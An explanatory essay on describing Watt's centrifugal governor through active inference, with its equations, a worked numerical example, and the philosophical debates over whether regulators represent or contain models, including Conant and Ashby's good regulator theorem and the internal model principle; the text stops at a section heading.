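# Watt governors, active inference and whether prediction depends on the observer

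## How can a Watt governor be described as making predictions?

A Watt governor is a device with two metal balls on a spinning shaft. It closes a steam engine's valve as the engine speeds up and opens it as the engine slows. James Watt adapted it to his steam engines in 1788, and the theory of automatic control is usually dated from then. Active inference is a mathematical framework from theoretical neuroscience that describes perception and action as two ways of reducing a single quantity, variational free energy. Under common assumptions, this quantity equals a sum of squared prediction errors plus terms that do not depend on the errors. Applying the framework to a system therefore means describing it as predicting what it will sense and acting to make the prediction come true.

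In *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020) describe the governor as if it were an agent minimising prediction error, and derive part of its standard equations from active inference. They conclude that the model in this description belongs to the observer, not the governor. They chose the governor because cognitive scientists had long used it as the stock example of a system that regulates without representing anything.

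That use goes back to the philosopher Tim van Gelder, who in 1995 contrasted the governor with the digital computer as models of how minds work. As *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) retells the contrast, a computer doing the same job would begin by measuring the flywheel's speed, while the governor has no symbols for anything inside or outside it. Its balls, arms and linkage push on one another.

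### The machine and its equations

The engine turns a heavy flywheel, which is geared to a vertical spindle. Two arms hang from the spindle, each with a ball at its end. At rest, the arms hang straight down and the steam valve is fully open. When steam enters, the flywheel and spindle speed up, and the balls swing outwards and upwards. As the arms rise, they move a sleeve along the spindle, and a linkage from the sleeve narrows the valve. Less steam reaches the engine, so the spindle slows, the balls sink and the valve opens again. If there is enough friction, these oscillations die away and the engine settles at a steady speed, with the arms at a constant angle.

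Two equations capture this. Let ψ be the angle between the arms and the vertical, and ω the angular speed of the flywheel. For the engine,

I · dω/dt = k cos ψ − G

where I is the flywheel's moment of inertia (its resistance to changes of speed), G is the torque of the load that the engine drives, and k is a constant that converts arm position into steam torque. When the arms hang straight down, cos ψ is 1 and the steam delivers its full torque k. As the arms rise, the torque falls. The single term k cos ψ thus stands in for the valve, the steam and the cylinder together.

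For the arms,

d²ψ/dt² = n²ω² sin ψ cos ψ − (g/l) sin ψ − (b/m) dψ/dt

where n is the gear ratio between flywheel and spindle, g the acceleration of gravity, l the length of the arms, m the mass of a ball and b a friction constant. The first term is the outward throw of the rotation, the second is gravity pulling the ball back down, and the third is friction.

At equilibrium nothing changes, so the steam torque equals the load and the outward throw balances gravity:

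cos ψ₀ = G/k

n²ω₀² = g/(l cos ψ₀)

The load determines the arm angle, which determines the speed. Together, these relations give ω₀ = √(gk/(n²lG)), so a more heavily loaded engine runs more slowly even when its governor works perfectly.

To study small disturbances, engineers replace the equations by linear ones that hold near equilibrium. Write Δψ = ψ − ψ₀ and Δω = ω − ω₀, and drop products of small quantities. The one delicate step is how the arm responds to its own displacement. Differentiating the first two terms of the arm equation with respect to ψ gives n²ω₀²(cos²ψ₀ − sin²ψ₀) − (g/l) cos ψ₀. With g/(l cos ψ₀) in place of n²ω₀², the two cosine terms cancel and −g sin²ψ₀/(l cos ψ₀) remains. The full linear system is

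d²Δψ/dt² = −[g sin²ψ₀/(l cos ψ₀)] Δψ − (b/m) dΔψ/dt + [2g sin ψ₀/(lω₀)] Δω

dΔω/dt = −(k/I) sin ψ₀ Δψ

The minus sign in front of the first bracket means that an arm pushed too high, with the speed unchanged, falls back. An online copy of the paper by Baltieri and colleagues omits the sign, and without it no amount of friction could make the governor stable. *Stability and Hopf Bifurcation in the Watt Governor System*, by Sotomayor, Mello and Braga, has the correct sign and starts from the same textbook equations by the mathematician Lev Pontryagin.

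Sotomayor, Mello and Braga's stability theorem, applied to these equations, requires b/m > 2G/(Iω₀). With less friction, the arms oscillate and the engine's speed surges with them, a common problem in the mid-nineteenth century as engineers refined the governor's construction. Even above the threshold, the linear equations are reliable only near equilibrium. *Bifurcation Analysis of the Watt Governor System*, by the same mathematicians, identifies settings at which a stable equilibrium and a stable oscillation coexist, so a large enough disturbance could leave the machine oscillating indefinitely.

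### A model written from the governor's side

Nothing so far involves prediction. Baltieri and colleagues bring it in by treating the arm angle ψ as something the governor observes, and by writing down a generative model, which is a probabilistic description of how hidden states produce observations. Theirs has two lines:

ψ = x + z

x′ = −α(x − ψ₀) + w

Here x is a hidden state of the engine, z is noise in the observation, w is noise in the dynamics, α is a positive constant, and the prime marks a rate of change inside the model. In the first equation, the observed angle is the hidden state plus some error. In the second, the hidden state drifts towards ψ₀, faster for larger α. The second equation only supplies a term in the free energy and is not run forward in time.

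This is a very thin description of a steam engine. It leaves out the flywheel, steam and gravity, and a real engine with its valve held still does not drift back to a preferred state by itself. Such mismatches are deliberate in this line of work. In *Nonmodular architectures of cognitive systems based on active inference*, Baltieri and Buckley (2019) simulate a block on a frictionless surface that has to stop at a given point. Its generative model includes an imaginary spring that pulls it there and an imaginary damper that slows it down. The model describes a world in which the block would reach the goal without help, and action then supplies the forces that the real world lacks.

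The noises z and w are both Gaussian with mean zero. Their precisions, P for z and Q for w, are the inverses of their variances. Precision is read as confidence in a signal, so a large P means high confidence in the observed angle, and a large Q means high confidence in the drift towards ψ₀.

The next ingredient is free energy. An observation that the model makes improbable has a high surprisal, −ln p(ψ). In most models surprisal is hard to compute, because one has to add up every hidden state that might have produced the observation. Buckley, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *The free energy principle for action and perception*, set out the usual way round this. Choose an approximate distribution q(x) over the hidden state and compute

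F = ∫ q(x) ln [q(x)/p(x, ψ)] dx

This F is the variational free energy. It equals the surprisal plus a measure of how far q lies from the exact Bayesian answer. That measure is never negative, so F is never smaller than the surprisal. Adjusting q brings F down towards the surprisal, but lowering the surprisal itself requires a different observation, and therefore action. Buckley and colleagues add that one cannot measure free energy directly in a physical system, because its value depends on interpreting the system's variables as encoding probabilities.

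If q is a narrow Gaussian centred on a best estimate μ, then F reduces, apart from constants, to −ln p(ψ, x) evaluated at x = μ. The logarithm of a Gaussian is a squared deviation times half the precision, with a minus sign, plus a term in the precision alone. For the governor's model this gives

F ≈ ½ [ P(ψ − μ)² + Q(μ′ + α(μ − ψ₀))² − ln(PQ) ]

Both squared terms are prediction errors. One error, ψ − μ, is the difference between the observed angle and the estimate. The other, μ′ + α(μ − ψ₀), is the difference between the estimate's motion and the motion the model predicts. F weights each squared error by its precision. The logarithm depends on neither error and disappears when one differentiates F with respect to μ or ψ.

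Perception and action now both follow the downhill slope of F:

perception: dμ/dt = μ′ + κₚ [ P(ψ − μ) − Qα(μ′ + α(μ − ψ₀)) ]

action: da/dt = −κₐ (∂ψ/∂a) P(ψ − μ)

The constants κₚ and κₐ are learning rates that set the speed of the descent. The action a does not appear in F and affects it only by changing what the governor observes. The second equation therefore contains ∂ψ/∂a, the change in arm angle per unit of action, which the modeller has to supply.

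Near equilibrium the arms hardly move, so Baltieri and colleagues set μ′ to zero. The perception equation then comes to rest at

μ = (Pψ + Qα²ψ₀)/(P + Qα²)

which is a weighted average of the angle that the governor observes and the angle ψ₀ that the model favours. A simulated agent in the review by Buckley and colleagues shows the same compromise. It starts at a temperature of 20, its model favours a temperature of 4, and its confidence is split equally between senses and model. As long as it cannot move, its estimate sits somewhere between the sensed and the desired temperature. Once the simulation lets it move, it travels to where the temperature really is 4, and the conflict disappears.

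### The two assumptions

The equations above do not yet look like anything in a steam engine. Two assumptions turn them into one.

Assumption one makes α very large. The weighted average shows what this does. With equal precisions, an α of 0.1 puts the estimate 99% of the way from ψ₀ to the observed angle. The estimate follows the arm, hardly any error remains for action to correct, and the result is close to passive perception. An α of 10 reverses the proportions and leaves the estimate only 1% of the way from ψ₀. In the limit μ = ψ₀, whatever the arm is doing. The governor derivation takes this step from Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *PID Control as a Process of Active Inference with Linear Generative Models*, where the same scheme yields a standard type of industrial controller and α is 100,000 in the simulations. A large α also makes the estimate settle far more quickly than the action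 changes, so the perception equation drops out altogether, leaving

da/dt ≈ −κₐ (∂ψ/∂a) P(ψ − ψ₀)

Fixing μ at ψ₀ turns the scheme into a regulator, but it also removes the part that resembled inference. Observations no longer revise the estimate, so the "prediction" is a constant in a feedback law. Baltieri and colleagues acknowledge this when they write that the expected hidden states are "only implicitly defined and effectively removed".

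Assumption two fills in the constants. The precision P becomes k/I, the learning rate κₐ becomes 1, and ∂ψ/∂a becomes sin ψ₀. The result is

da/dt = −sin ψ₀ (k/I)(ψ − ψ₀)

This is the engine's equation from the linear system above, dΔω/dt = −(k/I) sin ψ₀ Δψ, with a in place of Δω. The derivation neither uses nor produces the arm's equation, which contains the effects of the balls, gravity and friction. So a description that treats the governor as the agent and the engine as its environment recovers the behaviour of the engine. In a footnote, Baltieri and colleagues remark that one could equally call the engine the agent and the governor its environment.

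The derivation by itself gives a rate of action proportional to the angular error and opposite in sign, which is true of a great many feedback devices. The coefficient matches the engine's because Baltieri and colleagues chose three constants to make it match, as they openly say. The chosen values are odd if the terms are taken literally. P began as confidence in the observed angle, but setting it to k/I means that a heavier flywheel lowers that confidence, although the flywheel's weight has no bearing on how accurately anything could read the arm. The units do not fit either, because k/I is a number per second squared, while the precision of an angle does not involve time. The learning rate of "1" therefore has to supply the missing units. The derivation needs only a positive number for ∂ψ/∂a, and they set it to sin ψ₀ "for convenience".

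The paper is also inconsistent about what the action is. In the prose it is the opening of the valve, but in the final equation it is the speed of the engine. The equation is right if the action is engine speed, because a flywheel accumulates torque into speed over time. If the action is the opening of the valve, the equation describes a different machine, one whose valve keeps closing for as long as the arm stands above ψ₀. In Watt's design the valve follows the arm and stops moving when the arm does.

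### A worked example

If the arms are 0.2 m long, the gear ratio is 1, k = 2 N·m, the load is G = 1 N·m and the flywheel has I = 0.1 kg·m², then cos ψ₀ = 1/2 and the arms settle at 60°. The speed is ω₀ = √(9.81/(0.2 × 0.5)) ≈ 9.9 rad/s, or about 95 turns a minute. The coefficient in the action equation is sin 60° × 2/0.1 ≈ 17.3 per second squared, so if the arms are one degree too high, the engine slows by about 0.3 rad/s every second. Stability requires a friction ratio b/m above roughly 2 per second.

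The same numbers can be used to check ∂ψ/∂a. If the action is the engine's speed, the equilibrium equations imply that the settled arm angle shifts by 2/(ω₀ tan ψ₀), or about 0.12 radians, for each rad/s of a small change in speed. The derivation uses sin 60°, about 0.87, which is positive, as it must be for the argument to work, but more than seven times too large.

Now cut the load by 10%, to 0.9 N·m. At first the arms are still at 60° and the steam still delivers 1 N·m, so the spare 0.1 N·m accelerates the flywheel at 1 rad/s². The active inference description handles this moment well. The equilibrium angle for the new load is 63.3°, so the arms are now 3.3° below what the model "expects", and the action equation, with its coefficient recalculated for the new angle, gives an acceleration of 1.02 rad/s². With a fixed valve the engine would go on gaining speed at that rate. With the governor,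 and enough friction, it settles, but at a new speed:

| Load G (N·m) | Arm angle ψ₀ | Speed ω₀ (rad/s) | Change in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 56.6° | 9.4 | −4.7% |
| 1.0 | 60.0° | 9.9 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 63.3° | 10.4 | +5.4% |
| 0.5 | 75.5° | 14.0 | +41% |

So the governor holds the speed only approximately. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell pointed out in *On Governors* (1868) that with regulators of this kind a lighter load means a permanently higher speed, and he agreed with the engineer Siemens that they should be called "moderators rather than governors". A governor in Maxwell's strict sense starts a second mechanism that keeps increasing the resistance while the machine runs too fast, and so returns it to the same speed under any load within its range. The action equation describes a machine close to this one when *a* stands for the valve. Watt's device can be made stiffer, so that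 the speed changes less per unit of load, but by the stability condition of Sotomayor and colleagues it then needs more friction or a heavier flywheel to keep it from oscillating.

The expected arm angle ψ₀ depends on the engine's load, so it differs from a fixed goal such as a cruise control's target speed. In Baltieri and Buckley's cruise-control simulation, the modellers set the target at 10 km/h in advance. When a disturbance that the controller's model leaves out, such as wind, pushes the car off that speed, the controller brings it back. If ψ₀ were a goal fixed at 60°, the action equation would likewise return the arms to 60° and the engine to 9.9 rad/s after the load changed. In the real machine, the arms move to 63.3° and stay there. The equation remains true only if ψ₀ changes whenever the load does, and Baltieri and colleagues accordingly treat ψ₀ as an external input that reflects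 the load.

But the load acts on the flywheel, so at the instant it drops, every ball, arm and linkage in the governor has the same position and velocity as just before, while the "expected" angle has already jumped from 60° to 63.3°. The person writing the equations supplies the new value, using G and k to work out the angle at which the torques will balance.

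## Does the governor itself predict, or only its observer's description?

If a person has to calculate the expected angle, the governor itself seems to predict nothing. But philosophers had already disagreed for years about a more basic question, whether any part of the governor represents anything.

### Does the arm angle represent the engine's speed?

In *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), van Gelder listed the steps a computational governor would need. It would measure the flywheel's speed and compare it with the desired speed. If the two differed, it would measure the steam pressure, calculate the change in pressure needed and the valve adjustment to produce it, make the adjustment and start again. Watt's device does none of this and works by continuous mutual influence. Van Gelder took it as a model for the mind, which might work the same way. If so, the mind would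 be better studied with dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of quantities that change together, than with a theory of symbol processing.

The natural objection is that the arm angle represents the engine's speed. Van Gelder thought this intuition misleading and gave four arguments against it. The philosopher William Bechtel answered each of them in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998). For Bechtel, a representation stands in for something else, and a further process uses it because it does. In the governor, the arm angle stands in for the speed of the flywheel, and the valve uses the angle for that reason.

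Van Gelder pointed out that standard explanations of the governor never mention representations. Bechtel replied that the absence of the word does not matter. The flywheel's speed cannot move the valve directly, so Watt added the spindle and arms to turn speed into a form that could. Anyone who explains the machine to a newcomer has to mention that higher arms mean a faster engine. Van Gelder also argued that a correlation between arm angle and engine speed is not enough to make one a representation of the other. Bechtel agreed, so his definition of a representation requires something that uses it.

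The remaining two arguments are more fundamental. One is that the arms lag behind the engine except at equilibrium, so their angle usually does not match its speed. Bechtel treated the lag as error, and anything that represents must be capable of error. Following the philosopher Ruth Millikan, he gave the example of a radiation detector that has only ever produced false alarms. Its alarms still represent radiation leaks, because its function is to detect leaks. The governor can go wrong in a similar way. If rust jams the arms at 60° and the load then drops, the valve stays where it was at the old speed while the engine speeds up.

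Van Gelder's last argument, which he considered the deepest, was that the relation between arm angle and engine speed is too subtle for the notion of representation to capture, because the two are always "both determined by, and determining, each other's behavior". Bechtel saw no difficulty in this, since one thing can stand in for another and also help to change it.

Bechtel's argument is the stronger one in this exchange, but it relies on an undemanding definition of representation. He classed the arm angle as a very low-level representation, along with the cells in a frog's retina that fire when a small blob moves past. Baltieri and colleagues accept the point, and in a footnote they call the arm angle a "stand-in" in Bechtel's sense. The arm angle stands in for the engine's current speed, or its speed a moment ago. A prediction would also need an expected angle to compare with the actual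 one, and no part of the governor holds one. The valve responds to the angle alone. The closest thing to a comparison happens at the flywheel, where the load pulls against the steam, but the flywheel is part of the engine. So one can accept Bechtel's argument and still hold that the governor measures without predicting.

### The case for placing the model in the observer

Baltieri and colleagues follow the philosopher Anthony Chemero in separating metaphysical claims, about what a cognitive system is, from epistemological claims, about how scientists can best explain it. It is a metaphysical claim that the governor contains a representation of the engine, and an epistemological one that it helps to describe the arm angle as representing the speed. They find the metaphysical claim very hard to defend for the governor and offer their derivation only as a possible way of describing it.

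To search the governor for its generative model would be "simply a category mistake", they write. The noise terms z and w express an observer's uncertainty, and the very large α is the observer's assumption. They draw a comparison with Coulomb's law. A physicist calculates the force between two electrons from the distance between them, but it would be odd to explain the force by supposing that an electron does the calculation. The physicist E. T. Jaynes called this kind of error the "mind projection fallacy", which means mistaking the constructs we use to reason about the world for objects in it.

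Baltieri and colleagues also remark that the engine could equally be the agent, with the governor as its environment, which supports the same conclusion. If the observer decides which half is the agent, then redrawing the line assigns the "beliefs" to the other half, even though the machine itself is unchanged. They suggest that an asymmetry in how the two halves interact might give better grounds for choosing one as the agent, but leave that to future work.

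"Category mistake" is still too strong, because a machine can store a figure for its own uncertainty. A Kalman filter, a standard algorithm for estimating a hidden quantity from noisy measurements, keeps such a figure in memory and uses it to determine how much weight to give the next measurement. An engineer can read or overwrite the figure. So it makes sense to ask where a device stores its precision. The governor doesn't store one anywhere, but we learn this by examining the governor rather than by analysing the concept of precision.

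### How much of the description comes from the machine?

The equations of Baltieri and colleagues have three consequences that their paper does not derive. Each can be checked using the worked example (arms at 60°, speed 9.9 rad/s).

The governor's motion does not determine the precision P. The action equation multiplies P by the learning rate κₐ and the sensitivity ∂ψ/∂a, and only the product affects the motion. The example needs a product of 17.3. With a sensitivity of sin 60°, P = 20 and κₐ = 1 give that value, and so do P = 10 and κₐ = 2. Read literally, as precisions of an angle in radians, the first describes a governor that expects its observations to be off by about 13°, and the second one that expects them to be off by about 18°. Every ball and lever moves identically in both cases. Baltieri and colleagues come close to this point when they note that precision and learning rate play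 similar roles. The product, however, is a fact about the machine, because an observer who doubled it would calculate twice the engine's actual acceleration.

A device that stored its estimate would leave the observer less freedom in assigning precisions. Before α becomes very large, the ratio of P to Qα² fixes where the estimate μ settles between the observed angle and ψ₀. If some part of the device held μ, the observer could use its settled value to work out how heavily the device weights sensory input relative to its model. The absolute precisions would remain undetermined, because doubling both of them and halving both learning rates changes nothing. The governor has no part that holds μ, so the observer cannot recover even the ratio.

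The generative model also describes the engine incorrectly, because the engine does not drift back to ψ₀ by itself. If someone clamps the valve in its 60° position and cuts the load by 10%, the engine speeds up. Provided the arms keep pace with the rising speed, they pass the new "expected" angle of 63.3° after about half a second and are near 77° after five seconds.

A defender of the inferential description could answer that the mismatch is deliberate, like the imaginary spring in Baltieri and Buckley's simulation, and that representations can be false. But Millikan's radiation detector could also have been right, whereas nothing the clamped engine does would make the model right or lead the governor to revise it.

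On a more charitable reading, the model describes the engine with the governor attached. That combination does return to ψ₀ if it has enough friction. A very large α implies that the return is instant, but with a friction ratio b/m of 4 per second, the swings take about a second to shrink to 40% of their size. On this reading, too, the model describes what the governor achieves rather than the engine it has to control.

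By the condition of Sotomayor and colleagues, the example is stable only if b/m is above about 2.0 per second. At a ratio of 1, the linear equations give an oscillation with a period of about 0.7 seconds that doubles in size every 1.4 seconds, at least while the swings are small enough for those equations to hold. At a ratio of 4, the same disturbance dies away. The prediction-error equation is identical in the two cases because it does not include friction. With too little friction, therefore, the squared prediction error grows from swing to swing even though the engine's motion satisfies, at every instant, the equation that should reduce it.

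The problem is that the derivation uses ∂ψ/∂a, which treats the arm angle as a function of the action, as though the arms responded instantly. If they did, the error would shrink without oscillating, whatever the friction, at a rate of 15 per second with the value sin 60° or 2 per second with the more accurate 0.12. Real arms have inertia, so they respond late and overshoot.

This gives van Gelder's point about the lag more weight than Bechtel allowed it. Even if we call the lag a misrepresentation, we still need the equation of the arms to determine whether it is harmless or ruins the regulation. A modeller can put that equation into the simulated world outside the agent and watch the surging appear, but then Newton's mechanics explains the surging.

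### What one governor can establish

A model can describe a system well without the system containing the model. A single example is enough to show this, and the governor is one, even though the derivation is flawed. The description recovers one of the machine's equations, but nothing in the machine holds an estimate or a precision. This is relevant to neuroscience, where Baltieri and colleagues complain that claims about generative models in the brain rest mostly on evidence that is merely consistent with them.

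"Predictions in the eye of the beholder: an active inference account of Watt governors" also draws a much stronger conclusion, that generative models "are not internal representations for a system" but only a framework for its observer. The governor cannot support this general claim, because a Kalman filter does store and use an estimate and an uncertainty, as its owner can check. Finding out whether brains do anything similar requires experiments on brains, since a steam engine provides no evidence either way.

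Bruineberg and Baltieri, who co-wrote the governor paper, later extended the complaint about models to boundaries. They criticised the use of Markov blankets in the free energy principle, the broader theory behind active inference, which holds that living systems persist by minimising free energy. The Markov blanket of a variable in a network is a set of other variables such that, once you know their values, you can learn nothing more about that variable from the rest of the network. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a burglar alarm that reacts to movement. Once you know that something moved, learning that it was the neighbour's cat does not change the probability that the alarm went off.

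The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced blankets to reason about such networks. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and others have used them to mark the physical boundary between an organism and its surroundings. Bruineberg and colleagues call the first kind "Pearl blankets" and the second "Friston blankets", and object to arguments that switch between them. They also distinguish inference *with* a model, in which a scientist uses a model to draw conclusions about a system, from inference *within* a model, in which one part of the modelled system infers the state of another. Only inference within a model bears on where an organism or a mind ends, and it needs philosophical premises that the mathematics does not supply. The governor is a simple example, because the equations allow the agent to be on either side of the linkage.

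Some of the published replies dispute the diagnosis. Wiese (2022), in *Does the metaphysical dog wag its formal tail?*, denies that philosophical arguments from the free energy principle depend essentially on Markov blankets, or that they tend to derive strong metaphysical claims from innocuous formal assumptions. If he is right, the criticism by Bruineberg and colleagues applies to fewer arguments than they thought, but the point about the governor is unaffected. Kiefer and Hohwy defend using blankets to describe the boundaries of organisms by appealing to structural realism, the view that successful science gets the structure of the world right even where it cannot tell us the nature of the things that have that structure. Applied to the governor, this would be a reason to treat what the two descriptions share, the proportion between angular error and acceleration, as real, but not the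 confidence and expectation that only one of them contains.

### Being a model and having one

Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, agree that the governor does not have a model that it uses for inference. They prefer to say that it *is* a model of its environment from an external observer's point of view. Many systems can be models in this sense, but to have a model, a system must implement it and use it to infer. They suggest that having a model may matter for imagination, thinking about what might have been, some kinds of voluntary action, and perhaps the difference between conscious and unconscious perception.

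They also offer a test: one may suppose that a system has a model if doing so leads to testable predictions that nobody would have made otherwise. They add that the difference between being a model and having one is a matter of degree, and that instrumental and realist readings lie on a continuum. A modeller can start with a convenient description and refine it until it makes specific claims about mechanisms.

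The governor could be given such a test by shaking its arms at random for an hour, stopping, and then changing the load. An agent that stored a precision and learned it from experience would come to give less weight to an unreliable sense, so it should respond more weakly than before. The governor, if nothing has worn loose, will respond exactly as it did, because its response depends on the flywheel, the steam and the angle of the arms, and the shaking has altered none of these. A controller built around an adaptive filter that estimates its own measurement noise could pass the test.

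However, novel prediction is a rather lenient criterion for having a model. An observer can often predict unforeseen behaviour by describing a system in terms of beliefs and goals, without taking any view about what is inside it. Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance, in which the observer treats the system as a rational agent and works out what such an agent would do. "Real Patterns" (Dennett, 1991) argues that a pattern is real if using it gives a shorter description of the data than listing every detail. Two observers may trade accuracy against simplicity differently and so pick out different patterns in the same data. Both may be right, provided that each pattern does shorten the description.

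Dennett's criterion gives a good reason to think that interpreting the governor is not arbitrary. Observers can divide the product, 17.3, between confidence and learning rate however they like, or not mention confidence at all, but they will mispredict the engine if they get the product or its sign wrong. The criterion also shows why the governor is a poor candidate for the intentional stance. With a chess program, saying "it wants to save its queen" replaces an enormous calculation about circuits. The governor's physics is only two short equations, and the inferential description uses more constants than the one equation it recovers.

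Bruineberg and colleagues consider the purely instrumental reading of Markov blankets "less problematic but also less interesting" than its rivals. Colombo (2022), in *Nothing but a useful tool?*, replies that instrumentalism is both more interesting and more contentious than they suggest. Anyone who defends a theory only as a tool has to show what the tool does. Baltieri and colleagues concede that if virtually any system can count as minimising prediction error, the theory may explain little about cognition in particular. They defend active inference as a common language for results from control theory, cybernetics, psychology and physics, and Baltieri and Buckley did use it to derive a standard industrial controller from a generative model. But a common language is most useful when it lets a result from one field be used in another, and the active inference account of the governor omits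 the condition on friction that engineers with surging engines needed.

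## Must every good regulator contain a model?

The governor regulates an engine without storing a model of it. This seems to contradict one of the best-known claims in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. Conant and Ashby used the claim as the title of their 1970 paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. They also applied it to brains, and concluded that there could no longer be any question that the brain "must" model its environment.

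### What Conant and Ashby proved

The good regulator theorem concerns a single round of regulation. A system is in one of several states, each with a fixed probability. The regulator responds with an action, and the state and the action together determine an outcome. Regulation is successful if the entropy of the outcome is as low as possible. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. It is zero if the same outcome always occurs, and one bit if there are only two possible outcomes and they are equally likely.

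Suppose that in one state of the system a regulator sometimes takes an action leading to outcome 1 and sometimes an action leading to outcome 2. Shifting a little probability from one action to the other, in whichever direction makes the overall probabilities of the two outcomes more unequal, lowers the entropy, so the regulator was not optimal. In an optimal regulator, all the actions taken in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and all but one of them can be dropped. The regulator's action is then a deterministic function of the system's state. Conant and Ashby call this the simplest optimal regulator, and they count it as a model because the function maps the system's states to the regulator's actions.

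A stadium with a retractable roof shows how weak that requirement is. Dry and wet days are equally likely, the roof can be open or closed, and the outcome is a dry or wet pitch.

| Rule for the roof | Pitch on a dry day | Pitch on a wet day | Entropy of outcome | Is the roof's position a function of the weather? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always closed | dry | dry | 0 | Yes, a constant one |
| Open when dry, closed when wet | dry | dry | 0 | Yes |
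| Toss a coin when dry, closed when wet | dry | dry | 0 | No |
| Always open | dry | wet | 1 bit | Yes, a constant one |

The first three rules are optimal. The coin-tossing rule is not a function of the weather, so the paper's title is false as it stands. Conant and Ashby acknowledge such cases and set them aside as "unnecessarily complex". With the second rule, anyone who looks at the roof can tell whether it is raining. A roof that is always closed carries no information about the weather, but it also counts as a model, because a constant is a function. Thobani's *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* gives the example of a golf green sloped so that every putt goes in. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is then an optimal regulator and a "model" of where the hole is.

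Low entropy also doesn't mean the outcome is good. A groundsman who soaked the pitch every day would reduce the entropy to zero too. Conant and Ashby start with a set of good outcomes, such as a hunter's shot hitting a pheasant, but switch to entropy before the proof.

Conant and Ashby's "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System" calls a regulator that responds to errors, as Watt's governor does, "primitive and demonstrably inferior" to one that responds to their causes, because the error has to occur first. When icy air blows past a cow, nerves in its skin trigger extra heat before its blood has cooled. Watt's governor cannot respond to a lighter load until the engine has begun to speed up.

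### When a regulator does have to store a model

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that the mathematician John Baez in 2016 and the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth in 2021 pointed out the gap between the good regulator paper's title and its theorem. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth calls the title and summary perhaps the most misleading he has seen on a mathematics paper. He adds that the proof lets the regulator see the system's state directly, so a device that merely copied its input to its output could qualify as a model.

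Wentworth's repair has two stages. In the first, he gives the regulator only indirect evidence about the system and replaces low entropy with high expected utility as the goal. The best action then depends on the evidence only through the probabilities the evidence gives to the system's possible states. A regulator with no needless variation therefore behaves as if it worked out those probabilities and then discarded the evidence, though it need not work them out internally. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends this stage to entropy, and likewise says that the result constrains a regulator's inputs and outputs but not its internal structure.

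The second stage of Wentworth's argument constrains the regulator's internal state. Evidence now arrives in two rounds, and the second round determines the task. Before that round arrives, the regulator must store whatever it will need from the first, keeping as little as it can while still acting optimally. Wentworth also requires the tasks to be varied enough that, whenever two pieces of first-round evidence give different probabilities for the system's state, some task has a different best action for each. Under these conditions, what the regulator stores must be equivalent to those probabilities.

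Suppose a bettor reads the morning's weather data, may keep one short note, and at noon is offered a ticket that pays £1 if it rains. The price could be anything from 1p to 99p. At 35p, the ticket is a bad buy if the data imply a 30% chance of rain and a good one if they imply 40%. The note therefore has to distinguish 30% from 40%, and any other two chances with a possible price between them. Two sets of data that imply the same chance call for the same bets, so a minimal note will not distinguish them. If the price were always 35p, a note reading "buy" or "don't buy" would be enough.

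The governor always has the same task, and it responds continuously to the arm angle instead of storing evidence for a later decision. Wentworth's argument therefore gives no reason to expect the governor to contain a stored model.

### The internal model principle

Control engineers have their own version of the slogan, the internal model principle. It is a family of results about controllers that must cancel a class of disturbances or follow a class of signals. Informally, a good controller incorporates a model of the dynamics that generate those signals (Wonham, 2018, *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*).

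The simplest disturbance changes once and then stays constant, like a new load on an engine. A controller that only reacts to the current error can reduce the error this causes, but not to zero. To eliminate it, engineers add an integrator, a component that accumulates error over time. For an engine with valve opening v and target speed ω*, it could be

dv/dt = −c (ω − ω*)

where c is a positive constant. The valve keeps moving until the speed is exactly right and then stays at whatever opening the load requires. The "model" in this case is minimal. A constant load does not change, and once the error is gone, neither does v.

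Watt's governor has no such component, and its settled speed changes with the load. Because it does not regulate speed perfectly, the internal model principle does not imply that it has an internal model. The principle does apply to machines like Maxwell's strict governor, whose second mechanism keeps acting while the speed is wrong.

Manuel Baltieri, the first author of the governor paper, has since examined the principle with three colleagues. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, identify four assumptions in its more abstract form:

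- An environment that evolves by itself disturbs a plant, which is the thing to be regulated. The controller observes the plant's complete state.
- From any starting point, the whole system eventually enters a set of target states and stays there.
- Once it is there, the controller's next state depends only on the controller's present state.
- Once it is there, each state of the environment occurs together with exactly one state of the plant and controller.

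These are strong assumptions. Few animals observe everything they have to regulate. A controller that holds a noisy temperature within a margin must keep reacting inside that margin, which violates the third assumption. Baltieri and colleagues find the fourth hard to justify. Without it, the controller models the whole system, including itself, instead of just its environment.

Here, one system is a "model" of another if the second system's states can be sorted into groups, one for each state of the model, so that the groups follow one another just as the model's states do. Such a model can be trivial. For example, if a wall clock and the weather don't affect each other, the clock is a model of the combined system of clock and weather, but it carries no information about the weather.

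Baltieri and colleagues then connect this idea with Bayesian inference through an interpretation map, by which an observer assigns a belief to each internal state of a system. The assignment is valid if the belief changes as Bayes' rule requires whenever an input changes the state. To keep the mathematics simple, they treat a belief as a set of possibilities without probabilities. They prove that every internal model of the kind in the principle yields such an interpretation, in which the belief assigned to each state of the model is the corresponding group of states of the modelled system.

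The resulting inference makes no real use of its inputs, because the third assumption cuts the controller off from outside information once regulation is perfect. The beliefs change over time, but each depends only on the one before it, like the beliefs of somebody who follows a tide table without ever looking at the sea.

Thobani argues that even these conditions are too easy to meet. His example is a bicycle's suspension spring. Each height of the ground gives the spring a different length, and once the ground levels off, both stay constant, so the formal conditions hold. But the spring carries information about the ground only while the ground is pushing on it, and nobody could run it separately to predict the terrain ahead. The governor would qualify in much the same way if we counted any steady speed as success, since each load has its own arm angle. Thobani would reserve "model" for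 something whose predictions an agent or controller can use to succeed at a task. By that standard, an integrator is a doubtful case, and the governor's arms are not a model because they predict nothing.

### A theorem that covers every regulator

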